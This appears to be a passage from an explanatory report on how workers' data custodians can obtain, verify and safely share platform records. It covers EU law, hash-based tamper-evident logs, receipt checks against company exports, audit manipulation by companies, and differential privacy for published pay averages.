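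The court wanted drivers to specify what data was missing. Their lawyer, Anton Ekker, called this problematic because drivers would have to demonstrate what they had not received. A custodian could help by comparing many drivers' replies. If only one of a thousand replies contains a field called "late arrival", the other 999 drivers can ask for that field by name.

Researchers could test the custodian's effect fairly by randomly assigning half of a few hundred volunteers to request their records alone and the other half to request them through the custodian, then comparing the data fields each group received and the number of days they waited.

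The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, instead wants the law to give unions their own right to request data for collective trusts. It argues that a worker can do little with one person's data while the employer analyses everyone's. With this right, a custodian's leverage would not depend on how many workers sign a form.

### When a company pleads trade secrets

Companies often refuse to explain an algorithm because competitors could copy it or workers could game it. According to Eurofound, the Amsterdam appeal court held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions. In 2025, the EU Court of Justice took a less absolute position in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

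A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, but said that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more.

The judgment, which the legal database BAILII reproduces, gives people in her position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. Such an explanation suits a courier who wants to know why a score fell, but an auditor who wants to recalculate the score needs the formula.

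If the company believes that an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot rule out access in all such cases, as an Austrian law largely did.

The same procedure applies to other people's data. A court-appointed expert had said that the woman could check her score only by comparing it with those the company produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Foodinho's excellence score raises the same problem, because the software rescaled it using the lowest and highest values in the city. If the courier in Florence asked for those values, a regulator or judge might see them while the courier's custodian did not.

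The ruling is also limited to fully automated decisions, so a company can still argue that a member of staff made the final choice. It was slow to arrive, too. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company owed the woman a proper explanation, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce that decision.

### The Platform Work Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, removes several of these obstacles for people who work through apps. It covers systems that "take or support" significant decisions, so Uber could no longer block a request for an explanation by arguing that staff made the final decision. Most of its provisions on algorithms also protect self-employed workers.

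Platforms must tell workers and their representatives in writing which data and main parameters a system uses, and how important each parameter is. They must do this before introducing changes that affect working conditions, and whenever asked. Representatives of self-employed workers are entitled to this information only when they act on those workers' behalf to protect the workers' personal data.

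The Directive also extends the right to data portability to data generated through the work, including ratings and reviews. Platforms must provide free tools for using this right and, at the worker's request, send the data directly to a third party. The drivers asked the Amsterdam court for this in 2020. A custodian could have each new member authorise the transfer once, on joining, though the Directive does not specify whether one request can cover future records.

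Pedrazzi (2025), in *Bridging Law and Code in Algorithmic Management*, sees portability and transparency as complementary, arguing that a cooperative of couriers could pool the files they obtain and use them to audit pay or the allocation of orders. This is a legal argument about what could happen, and the table below suggests where it would be difficult to put into practice. The table applies the three sets of rights to Foodinho's records based on what the legal texts appear to say, since courts have not settled every point.

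| Record | GDPR access | GDPR portability | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's locations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customers' ratings | Yes, usually anonymised | Uncertain | Yes, if customers' own rights are safe |
| Excellence score | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| Weights in the formula | An explanation, if the decision was fully automated | No | Main parameters and their relative importance |
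| Other couriers' values | No | No | No |

Representatives can obtain totals and averages for the whole workforce, such as the number of workers and their average hours and income. These figures cannot show whether the software treated two similar couriers differently. The Directive also sets no minimum period for keeping logs, so a platform could delete the records that mattered and still comply with a later transfer request.

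Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only four did so on time (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, 2026). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the Directive. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania.

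The delay matters because workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. The courier in Florence can turn to Italian law, but a courier in Berlin still has only the GDPR. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that a month before the deadline, the upper house of the German parliament was asking the government for a draft bill.

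The Directive covers only platforms that organise work at a customer's request, at least partly online, using automated systems, so it does not apply to most workplaces. A hospital that uses software to draw up nurses' rotas would not normally be covered, nor would a warehouse that uses software to set its employees' picking targets.

### Convention 193 and the AI Act

Outside the EU, similar rights may come from a treaty. In June 2026 the conference of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted Convention 193 on platform work. According to Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), the treaty requires platforms to inform workers about automated systems, explain significant decisions in writing when workers ask, and review certain decisions, including suspensions and refusals to pay. Workers can also request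 access to their personal data. Privacy International welcomes the treaty but finds some of its language on automated decisions vague. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, so for now a custodian can cite it to governments but can't use it to get new records.

The EU's AI Act could help ensure that records exist when someone asks for them. It classes as high-risk many AI systems that recruit, evaluate, monitor, promote or dismiss workers, or that allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. The Act applies to warehouses and offices as well as platforms. Developers must build automatic logging into these systems, and both developers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

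These duties do not entitle workers to the logs. Workers would still have to file access requests, which cover only personal data. Six months is also much shorter than the thirty-two months the drivers in Amsterdam waited, so a custodian would have to send requests routinely, before any dispute. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A fixed formula such as Foodinho's, with five inputs or four weights, could fall outside it however much it affects a worker's income.

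The logging duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for employment systems to as late as 2 December 2027, and a custodian would be unwise to count on them before then.

### Collecting records without the company

In much of the United States, drivers and couriers have no general right to a copy of their data. California's privacy law is an exception and gives companies 45 days to reply to a request. Elsewhere, workers mostly have to record the evidence themselves.

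Screenshots are the simplest method. Dan Calacci, then a doctoral researcher at MIT, built a tool for workers at the grocery delivery service Shipt who suspected that a new algorithm had changed their pay. Workers submitted screenshots of their pay history, and the tool extracted the figures and returned the results in a usable form. Tech Monitor reports that the tool tracked pay over six to nine months. An access request might have produced the same figures sooner, but the workers could take screenshots without the company's permission or going to court.

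UberCheats, a Chrome extension, helped Uber Eats couriers spot discrepancies in their pay. Driver's Seat helped workers collect and analyse data from Uber, Lyft and DoorDash. A navigation app can record the distance driven and the time of each trip independently of the platform, as Guillaume's did in Geneva, but it cannot record which jobs the platform offered or what the customer paid.

A payroll-account connection is less work. The worker authorises an intermediary to read their account with the platform or the employer's payroll provider, and the intermediary copies jobs and payments automatically. It may be able to retrieve months of history at once, whereas a tracking app records nothing from before it was installed. But the connection can only copy what the account displays, the company can break it by changing how people log in, and another business can see what workers earn.

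All these methods miss whatever the company never shows the worker. Researchers at the Workers' Algorithm Observatory analysed more than a million comments from online communities of platform workers and interviewed workers. They found that drivers lacked information about promotions, fares, routes and the allocation of jobs. Even a trip's destination might appear only to drivers in a higher reward tier. Workers can use screenshots to document that this information was missing, but not to recover it.

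Some American cities obtain platform data by law. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2024) requires platforms to submit regular reports, including anonymised records about individual workers. These reports go to the city, so a custodian would have to request them from it.

Warehouse workers would probably find it harder than couriers to collect their own records, although this is an inference from app-based work. Couriers run the management software on their own phones, whereas warehouse pickers often use the employer's scanner, and the employer may forbid phones on the floor.

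### Records that stay out of reach

Even if every member's request succeeded, the custodian would not have the model, meaning the formula or trained program that turns data into decisions. Access rights cover data about a person, and a model is usually not about any particular person. The Platform Work Directive should reveal the main parameters and their relative importance, which for Foodinho would be close to the formula. It would reveal much less about a system that learns from millions of past orders, because the importance of one input can depend on all the others.

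A worker's own file also leaves out the jobs offered to other workers. Suppose a courier believes that the software unfairly sends the best orders to someone else. To judge the complaint, an auditor needs to know who else was nearby, how the software ranked them and who received the orders. Other couriers' files show where they were and which orders they received, but the ranking may not be in any courier's file.

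Pooling helps less than one might expect. If a share *p* of the city's couriers belong to the custodian, and each order has *k* candidates who are equally likely to be members, the chance that the custodian holds the records of all the candidates is

*pᵏ*

If 30% of workers are members and each order has five candidates, all five will be members for about 0.2% of orders (0.3⁵). Even with 80% membership, the figure is only about 33%. An auditor can learn something from incomplete sets of candidates, but will rarely have records from every candidate for an order.

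Finally, the company that receives the request may not be the one that holds the logs. In the Austrian case, the phone operator refused the contract, but Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score. Similarly, some German food delivery couriers work for subcontractors while the platform's app manages them. The Platform Work Directive requires member states to give these couriers the same protection as those the platform engages directly, but workers outside its scope have no equivalent rule.

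Under the GDPR, who must answer a worker's access request depends on the vendor's role. If the vendor stores data only on the employer's instructions, the employer must answer and the vendor must help, though in practice the employer may never ask it to. If the vendor decides for itself why and how to use the data, for example to compare workers across several clients, it must answer requests itself, and the worker must send it a separate one. Many workers will not know the vendor's name, but they can ask the employer, because an access request also entitles them to learn who has received their data.

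## Whether the records are complete and unaltered

Once a courier's file reaches the custodian, the company can no longer edit that copy. But the predicted independence from the company also depends on the records' provenance, meaning who created them, when, and what anyone has done to them since. Storing a copy doesn't establish who created the records, when they did so, or whether anyone altered them before the custodian received them.

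### Faults in Uber's exports

For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues audited Uber's pay in the UK using files that 258 drivers had obtained through Worker Info Exchange. A typical reply from Uber contained 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them tables from its internal systems. The researchers worked out what the columns meant using a guide from Uber, drivers' weekly earnings reports, and answers from drivers and organisers.

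The files had no trip identifier, so the researchers had to match the table of trips to the table of payments by the time on each row. This worked for trip payments, but not for passengers' discounts or for fees such as London's congestion charge. Uber subtracts both when it calculates the average take rate it reports to drivers, which is the share of the customer's payment that it keeps. The researchers therefore could not have calculated the take rate for a single trip the way Uber does.

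Until February 2022, a column called "original fare" held the price the customer paid. Individual drivers confirmed this, and the commission listed for each trip in the payments table was always the correct percentage of that fare, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2022 the commissions disappeared, and the column apparently began to hold something else under the same name. It returned to the customer's price in February 2023, when Uber introduced dynamic pricing. The researchers could not calculate take rates for the year in between.

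That was the year just before dynamic pricing, when a before-and-after comparison most needs data. The gap may have an innocent cause, because Uber was changing how it charged for trips after the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that its drivers were workers. Uber said that passengers would now pay it directly, so a service fee was no longer suitable. An auditor cannot tell from the files alone whether the change to the fare column was a side effect, but that year is missing from the comparison either way.

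A custodian could have noticed the change early by checking whether the commission in each new export still equalled the advertised share of the fare. The first export after February 2022 would have failed that check. Drivers could then have asked customers what they were paying, but Uber has since banned drivers from asking this.

Binns and colleagues value these exports as "ground-truth data directly from companies", rather than data that has passed through an intermediary. The exports supported findings unwelcome to Uber, so a company's own records can still be evidence against it. But they show only what Uber's systems recorded, and even that can be hard to interpret, as the fare column shows.

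### Half the users missing from Facebook's research data

Social Science One, a consortium of academics founded in 2018, obtained data from Facebook for research on elections and democracy. The data counted how often people viewed, clicked and shared web links. On 10 September 2021 Facebook announced that its US figures had left out everyone with no detectable political leaning, about half of its users there. By then researchers had used the data for two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*.

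ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) credits Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher in Italy, with catching the error. Engadget reports that the error came to light because of a transparency report Facebook released in August. The check therefore depended on a second set of figures from Facebook, and it would have missed the error if Facebook had produced both sets from the same faulty table.

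Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured how the faulty data had affected their own estimate of the share of clicks on Facebook links that went to fake news. The estimate was 10% with the faulty data and 7% with the corrected data. The lower figure matched an estimate from the audience research company Nielsen, once the researchers had filtered Nielsen's data in the same way. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, so an auditor who looked only for changes that made the company look better would have missed it.

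The filter affected the estimate more than the error did. Facebook's data covered only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, and fake news is more likely to pass that threshold. The share of fake news was 2.5% in Nielsen's unfiltered data, so the filter, which Facebook had disclosed, nearly tripled the estimate. Similarly, a platform could give a custodian an accurate table of completed jobs that omits cancelled ones.

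When a company supplies records for its whole workforce, comparing totals is an easy way to detect missing workers. If Foodinho gave a custodian its 2022 records and they covered only 18,000 of the 36,545 couriers it had reported to the Italian regulator, the difference would be obvious.

### Sealing the log with hashes

Somebody could also edit the log later, for example after a courier complains. Tamper-evident logging lets outsiders detect such edits, though it does not prevent them. It relies on hash functions, which turn a record of any length into a short code, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the record gives a completely different code, and no one knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same code.

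Suppose Foodinho's software makes 10,000 decisions a day. With the method described in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, the company and the custodian would proceed as follows:

1. The company's software writes each decision in a fixed format and hashes it. The format matters because "4.2" and "4.20" have different hashes.
2. The software joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 5,000. It repeats this to get 2,500, then 1,250, then 625, until one hash remains after 14 rounds. The whole structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
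3. At midnight the company sends the root to the custodian, which stores it with the date.
4. Months later, the courier in Florence receives the record of the missed Saturday shift. The company also sends the hash that was paired with it in each round, about 14 in all. The custodian hashes the record, combines the result with the first of these hashes, hashes again, and continues to the top.

If the result equals the stored root, the record was in that night's log and has not changed since.

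The 14 hashes take up only 448 bytes. The number of hashes grows slowly because each extra round doubles the number of records the tree can hold. In a test reported in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), a proof for one event among 80 million took up 3 kilobytes. An older method that linked every event to the one before could have required 800 megabytes.

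The custodian has to keep the old roots and check the tree against them. Otherwise, according to transparency.dev, a company could alter a record and recalculate the whole tree without anyone knowing. Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing." They also warn that whoever runs the log could show different versions to different people. The custodian should therefore compare its roots with those the company sends to anyone else, such as a labour inspectorate.

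Computing time and storage are unlikely to be obstacles. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a similar log for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and in tests it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history. They published the roots on a public blockchain, but they consider this worthwhile mainly when the two sides have not agreed on a neutral recipient. Platforms and workers could easily fail to agree on one, since a platform may regard a workers' custodian as an opponent. Lodging the same root with a commercial timestamping service would be simpler, if both sides accepted the service.

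The custodian could also hold roots that cover the whole workforce, including people who never joined, without receiving anyone's data. The company would need to add a random value to each record before hashing it, because a score between 0 and 5 has so few possible values that someone could otherwise hash them all and look for a match.

If the company deletes the log, a custodian that holds only the root can prove that the log existed but cannot recover its contents. The company can also edit the log freely until it lodges the root, so if it lodges roots daily, it has up to a day to make changes. The company would also have to agree to lodge roots, or a law or regulator would have to require it.

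The custodian can protect its own credibility by hashing the files it holds, and it needs no one's permission to do so. Uber, for example, might say that a trust with links to a union had altered a driver's file. If the custodian hashes each file on arrival and registers the hash with a timestamping service, it can show that the file has not changed since that day.

### Entries that are false, missing or withheld

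A hash can show that a record has not changed since the company sealed it, but not that the record was true. Foodinho's staff entered "other" as the reason for disabling a dead courier's account, and a check against a Merkle tree would confirm only that the entry was unaltered. Uber's "original fare" column would also pass, even if the meaning of the numbers had changed, as long as the numbers themselves had not.

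A hash also cannot reveal an event that the software never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their system, which protects only the events that reach it. If a platform's software does not record which couriers it passed over for an order, the root will still be valid, but the auditor will have no record of those couriers to examine.

A company could also log everything and then hand over only part of it. The 14 hashes prove that a given record belongs to the log, but not that the courier received all of their records. Crosby and Wallach partly solve this by attaching labels to the branches of the tree, so that a search for every event with a certain label comes with proof that the results are complete. If the label were the courier's code, the courier could check that no sealed entry was missing from the reply. The same technique lets a company delete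 old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which is useful where data protection law limits how long it may keep personal data.

### Logs of software built on language models

An auditor who has Foodinho's formula and its inputs can recalculate a score, but this kind of check may fail for software built on a language model, such as a program that drafts performance reviews. The log for such software needs at least the full prompt, the exact version of the model, the output, and every tool call (a request from the model to another program, such as a search of attendance records) with the reply. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose also recording the settings that control how varied the answers are, any filters on the output, and who approved the system for use. They caution that such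 a log shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. Running the model again may not reproduce the output, because models usually choose each word partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, the answer can change, because a server often processes several requests together and the size of the batch can affect how it adds up and rounds numbers (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a fix from the company Thinking Machines Lab that gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model but cut the amount of work the server could do by about 61.5%. Unless an employer uses a similar fix, the stored output is the best evidence of what the software gave a manager, and a different answer on a second run does not prove that anyone tampered with the log.

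### Checking records against workers' receipts

To find out whether a record was false or missing from the start, the custodian needs evidence from outside the company's log. Workers may have receipts such as a screenshot of a job offer, a payment notice or their phone's location history. For each receipt, the custodian looks for the matching entry in the company's export and compares the details. If the Florence courier's phone was at the starting point during the check-in window, a "no-show" entry in the log needs explaining.

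Binns and colleagues did something similar when they asked drivers and customers to confirm what the fare column meant. They did not try to estimate how many trips were missing, but a custodian with enough receipts could.

Suppose a share *p* of the records is missing at random and the custodian checks *n* independent receipts. Each receipt has a probability of 1 − *p* of finding its record in place. The chance of exposing at least one gap is therefore

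1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of records missing | Receipts checked | Chance of exposing a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 460 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

If 1% of records are missing, checking 300 receipts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing record. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues apply the same reasoning to files in cloud storage. They find that if 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks are damaged, 460 random checks have more than a 99% chance of detecting it, but that detecting small amounts of damage would take far more checks.

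In their setting, the checker picks the blocks at random. A custodian can use only the receipts that workers happen to have, and the company might not choose which records to delete at random either. If it deleted only the job offers that its software withdrew before anyone saw them, no worker would have a receipt for them, and the custodian could not detect the deletions however many receipts it collected. A company could also leave intact the files of workers it suspects of keeping receipts.

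A formula by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, gives a sense of how much this matters. They consider an auditor who hides questions with known answers among the real ones, and they let *q* be the probability that the company fails to recognise such a question. Applied to receipts, the chance of detection becomes

1 − (1 − *qp*)ⁿ

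With 1% of records missing and 300 receipts, the chance of finding at least one missing record is 95% if the company has no idea which records workers can check (*q* = 1). It falls to 78% if *q* is 0.5, to 26% if *q* is 0.1, and to zero if the company always knows.

Accidental gaps can also invalidate the figure, because they tend to cluster. Suppose an export error deletes the complete histories of 1% of drivers. If the 300 receipts come from 300 drivers, the chance of noticing the error is still 95%. If they come from ten drivers with 30 receipts each, it is only about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A custodian should therefore prefer a few receipts from each of many workers to a large number from one.

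A mismatch does not prove that the company did anything wrong. A phone's clock may be off, or the app may have merged two deliveries into one entry. Without a trip identifier, the custodian may have matched the receipt to the wrong row. Workers can also edit screenshots, and someone with a pay claim has a reason to. The custodian can reduce the risk of edited screenshots by having members upload receipts the same day and hashing them on arrival, before anyone knows which ones will matter.

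The company also partly controls which receipts exist. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, it removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports, and it does not let drivers ask passengers what they paid. Drivers could still check their own pay, but passengers had the best evidence of Uber's cut. A custodian that wants to check fares may therefore need to recruit passengers too.

### Companies that know what an auditor will check

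A company that expects an audit can also change what the auditor sees. Recent research on this problem mostly covers audits in which an outsider sends test cases to an algorithm and examines the answers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators usually have to announce such audits in advance, which lets the company give the auditor fairer answers than it gives its users.

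A company may need only a few false answers to pass an audit. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit with 400 test cases, split equally between two groups of people, that limits how differently the company may treat the groups. A company that exceeds the limit by one percentage point can pass by changing two answers.

There is less evidence than theory that companies do this, and the evidence concerns social media. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public Ad Library. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. A former Meta fraud investigator called this "regulatory theater" in the Reuters report, which Carrier Management (2025) reprinted. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Meta rejected the description and said the removals were genuine enforcement. Both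 accounts could be partly true. Deleting a scam advertisement protects people, but if Meta deleted mainly those that regulators would find, the library no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere on the site.

In another case, Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation that outside scientists ran with the company. Both cases show that a company that helps with an audit still controls the system being studied, though neither is evidence that Uber or Glovo has treated auditors differently from workers.

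The research suggests two remedies, both of which depend on secrecy. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a company knows what evidence the auditor will compare its answers with, it can always produce answers that look both fair and honest. Evidence that the auditor gathers independently and keeps private can expose the manipulation, though not with certainty. This strongly supports using receipts, provided the custodian does not reveal which ones it has. Godinot and colleagues instead have the company answer many more test cases than the auditor needs, and use a cryptographic method to hide which answers the auditor reads. The company would then have to falsify far more answers to be confident of passing.

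A custodian that relies on access requests cannot keep as much secret, because every request names a worker. The company knows whose records it is about to export, and it may guess that these workers keep receipts. But the custodian gets records of decisions that the software made about real workers, often years before anyone planned an audit. To mislead the auditor, the company would have to alter these existing records, whereas in a test it would only have to change how the software responds during the test.

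Roots would make it much harder to alter records after the fact. If Foodinho lodged a root every night in March, it could not secretly change its March records to suit a request that arrived in June. It would have had to falsify the entries in March, before it knew which couriers would ask for their data or which had kept a screenshot.

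## Releasing records to outside auditors

An auditor who wants to test how Uber pays its drivers needs to read records of their trips and payments. The custodian must give access to these records without exposing where each driver lives or whom they carried. Worker Info Exchange faced this problem when it supplied drivers' records to Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford, who describe the arrangement in some detail.

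### From application to publication

Before releasing records, the custodian should ask what the auditor wants to find out and which fields that requires. In the Oxford case the two sides worked this out together. Two researchers regularly spent days in Worker Info Exchange's offices, and 15 drivers discussed early charts of their data with a researcher and an organiser. They settled on hourly pay, Uber's share of fares, unpaid waiting and the predictability of work. An auditor who applies from outside would have to state its questions and the fields it needs in writing. A study of hourly pay, for example, needs the time and payment for each trip but not the passenger's address.

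The drivers' mandates to Worker Info Exchange already covered research as well as worker advocacy. The researchers drew up a data transfer agreement and obtained approval from their university's ethics committee. They also carried out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people in the data, and helped Worker Info Exchange update its own assessment and security before it shared anything. They asked legal experts whether Uber could object on grounds such as trade secrecy, and concluded that the risk was low.

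The researchers wrote a tool that staff without technical training could use to clean the files and join the tables. It ran on a dedicated laptop in Worker Info Exchange's offices, and only one senior staff member could use the laptop. A second program removed names, email addresses and other sensitive fields, and replaced Uber's ID for each driver with a hash. A driver or Worker Info Exchange could still trace a hash back to a person, but the researchers could not.

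If a custodian rounded the times to the nearest hour before using them to match trips to payments, nobody could calculate Uber's share of a fare afterwards.

The researchers did the analysis on Oxford's own computers. They call the data "aggregate", but it must still have been detailed, because they trained models to predict the pay for individual trips from more than 60 variables. Once Oxford had a copy, Worker Info Exchange depended largely on the agreement to control what happened to it.

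Before publication, someone should check that the results do not reveal information about any individual. Even averages can do this. Suppose a custodian publishes average pay of £17.00 an hour for 11 drivers, then £16.50 for the remaining ten after one leaves. Anyone can work out that the driver who left earned £22 an hour (11 × 17 − 10 × 16.50). Binns and colleagues do not describe a separate check of this kind, although their charts mostly pool many drivers.

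Their paper gives a public address for the code and data behind the analysis. Other people can use the code to check the calculations. Publishing individual trips would be much riskier than publishing code, since anyone could copy the trip records without signing an agreement.

### Copies, secure environments and aggregates

A custodian can support an audit without sending the auditor a copy of the records. It can let the auditor log in to a secure environment, where the auditor can analyse them but take away only results that staff have checked. Or it can do the calculations itself and release only totals and averages.

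| | Questions it permits | Questions it makes difficult | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Almost any, including comparisons with outside data | Few | The custodian cannot see what the auditor does with it |
| Secure environment | Detailed ones, such as whether similar couriers received similar orders | Those that need unusual software or evidence the auditor wants to keep private | Staff have to check every result |
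| Aggregates only | Trends in average pay, hours or waiting time | Whether the software treated two similar workers differently | The auditor cannot check the underlying records |

Driver's Seat, the American drivers' cooperative, released only aggregates. According to Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), it anonymised members' data and shared combined datasets and findings with local governments and transport agencies. Aggregates can help a city see where ride-hailing cars cause congestion, but they are a weak basis for an audit. When Uber's "original fare" column changed meaning in February 2022, the Oxford team could compare individual fares with commissions. In monthly averages, the same fault might have looked like a sudden change in prices.

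For most audits, a secure environment is probably the best compromise. The auditor can examine every row, and the custodian can end access on the day the agreement expires. The drawback is the cost of paying someone to maintain the system and read the output. Universities and statistics offices already run such environments for sensitive research data, so a small custodian could ask one to host its records. Binns and colleagues call for research infrastructure that protects privacy and that participants govern collectively.

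### Why a code does not hide a driver

Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes that a key holder can reverse. It stops a casual reader from recognising a driver, but the pattern of trips remains and can be as distinctive as a name.

The Oxford team's data contained about 1.5 million trips over nine years, or roughly one every three minutes. If the trips were spread evenly, a given trip would have a 73% chance of being the only one to begin in its minute. So a passenger who obtained the file, knew that their driver had taken part and remembered when the ride began could often find it from the time alone. They could then use the code on that row to find all the driver's other trips in the data. At busy hours more trips begin in the same minute, but a pick-up point or a second remembered ride would usually be enough to identify the right one.

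Locations also give clues about who a driver is. The place where a driver goes online most mornings is probably close to home, and regular breaks might show that the driver attends a mosque or a clinic. Uber would not need these clues, because it has the original records and could match them to the auditor's file by time.

Hashing an ID does not solve this. Unless the custodian adds a secret value to the ID before hashing it, someone may be able to work out the ID from its hash. In 2014, New York City released a year of taxi trips with hashed licence numbers, and a software engineer reversed the hashes within hours.

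A custodian can reduce these risks by rounding times and replacing coordinates with districts after joining the tables. It can also give each driver a different code for every audit, so that two auditors cannot easily merge their files. However, the custodian can remove less detail when the audit examines how software allocates orders, because the software may have used distance and timing to allocate them.

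### Passengers, customers and colleagues

A driver's file also describes people who never joined the custodian. One row might record a passenger's journey from home to a cancer clinic. The driver can consent only for themselves, and the custodian usually has no way to contact the passenger. Binns and colleagues' ethics statement covers drivers' privacy and the risk that Uber will retaliate against them, but does not discuss passengers.

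EU and UK data protection law still protects passengers who could be identified. The custodian needs a lawful ground other than consent to process their data, and may keep only what the audit requires. It must normally inform the passengers, but if that would take disproportionate effort, a public notice is the practical substitute. The agreement should forbid the auditor to identify or contact passengers. Most pay audits could leave out exact addresses.

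Outside ride-hailing, the third parties in a worker's records are often colleagues. A warehouse log might show who worked beside whom, and a performance file might quote a named colleague's complaint. Colleagues are easier to contact than passengers but also easier to recognise, since members of a small team can often identify each other from a shift pattern. This is an extrapolation from ride-hailing, and the right safeguards would depend on the workplace.

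Delacroix and Lawrence discuss a similar problem with genetic data, which also reveals facts about the provider's relatives. They suggest a trust in which one person contributes data for the benefit of others, such as their children, and think the model might suit other shared data. A drivers' trust could similarly name passengers as beneficiaries, but its trustees would then owe loyalty both to drivers who want higher pay and to passengers who might want lower fares.

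### Adding noise to an average

Delacroix and Lawrence suggest differential privacy as one way to prevent data trusts from making people easier to trace. A method of publishing results is differentially private if changing any one person's data makes little difference to the probability of each possible result. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits the size of that difference. With ε = 1, changing one person's data can make a result at most *e* (about 2.7) times as likely.

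Suppose a custodian wants to publish drivers' average hourly pay, and the number of drivers is already public. It would take four steps:

1. Reduce each driver's records to one value, their average pay per hour.
2. Clip the values to a range of £0 to £40, so that £46 counts as £40.
3. Calculate the average. Changing one driver's value can now move it by at most £40 divided by the number of drivers, *n*.
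4. Add a random amount from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides.

The standard deviation of this noise, a measure of its typical size, is

√2 × 40 / (*n* × ε)

For the 258 drivers in the Oxford study and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about £0.22. If the true average were £16, the published figure would fall between about £15.54 and £16.46 in 95% of cases. For a subgroup of ten drivers, the standard deviation is about £5.66, and the 95% range would be about £4 to £28.

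A £40 clipping limit is reasonable if working time includes waiting for jobs. Under Uber's narrower definition, drivers in the Oxford study averaged about £36 an hour in the year after dynamic pricing began, so clipping could noticeably lower the average. Raising the limit to £80 would avoid much of that but double the noise.

Each extra result released weakens the privacy protection. If the custodian splits a combined ε of 1 equally across twelve monthly averages for the 258 drivers, each average gets an ε of 1/12, and the noise in each figure rises to about £2.63.

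A custodian can recover much of the lost accuracy by choosing carefully which statistic to publish. Binns and colleagues had records for 114 drivers from both before and after dynamic pricing, and these drivers' average pay fell by £1.45 an hour. If a custodian published the two averages with ε = 0.5 each, the noise in their difference would have a standard deviation of about £1.40, almost as large as the fall. If it published only the average change per driver, with each change clipped to between −£10 and £10, the standard deviation would be about £0.25.

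### Small groups and discrimination

About 4% of the 258 drivers were women, or roughly ten people. If an auditor published a comparison of women's and men's pay, the £5.66 noise just calculated would therefore hide a pay gap of £2 an hour. Reducing the noise to £0.50 would have required about 113 women. At the same proportion of women, the study would have needed more than 2,800 drivers, eleven times as many as took part.

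A simpler rule, which withholds any figure based on fewer than ten people, has a similar effect. The women's average might just pass, but an average for women over 50 would not. Under both rules, privacy protection is strictest for the groups whose members may find it hardest to prove discrimination, which benefits a company accused of discriminating against them.

The custodian can ease the conflict by separating analysis from publication. An auditor could compare exact figures inside a secure environment and give the result in confidence to a regulator or court, while the public version contains noise or omits the group. The public would then have to rely on people who have seen the evidence. The ten women could instead agree to publish their exact average, provided each accepts that the other nine could work out her pay by combining the average with their own pay.

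### When a member withdraws

Under EU and UK law, people can withdraw consent at any time, but this does not make earlier use of their data unlawful. A driver who leaves after publication therefore cannot undo the published average. It is less clear whether the driver's remaining records must be deleted. Delacroix and Lawrence point out that the GDPR lets researchers keep data despite an erasure request if deleting it would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one person's records would rarely have that effect in a group of 258 drivers, but it might if the group were ten women.

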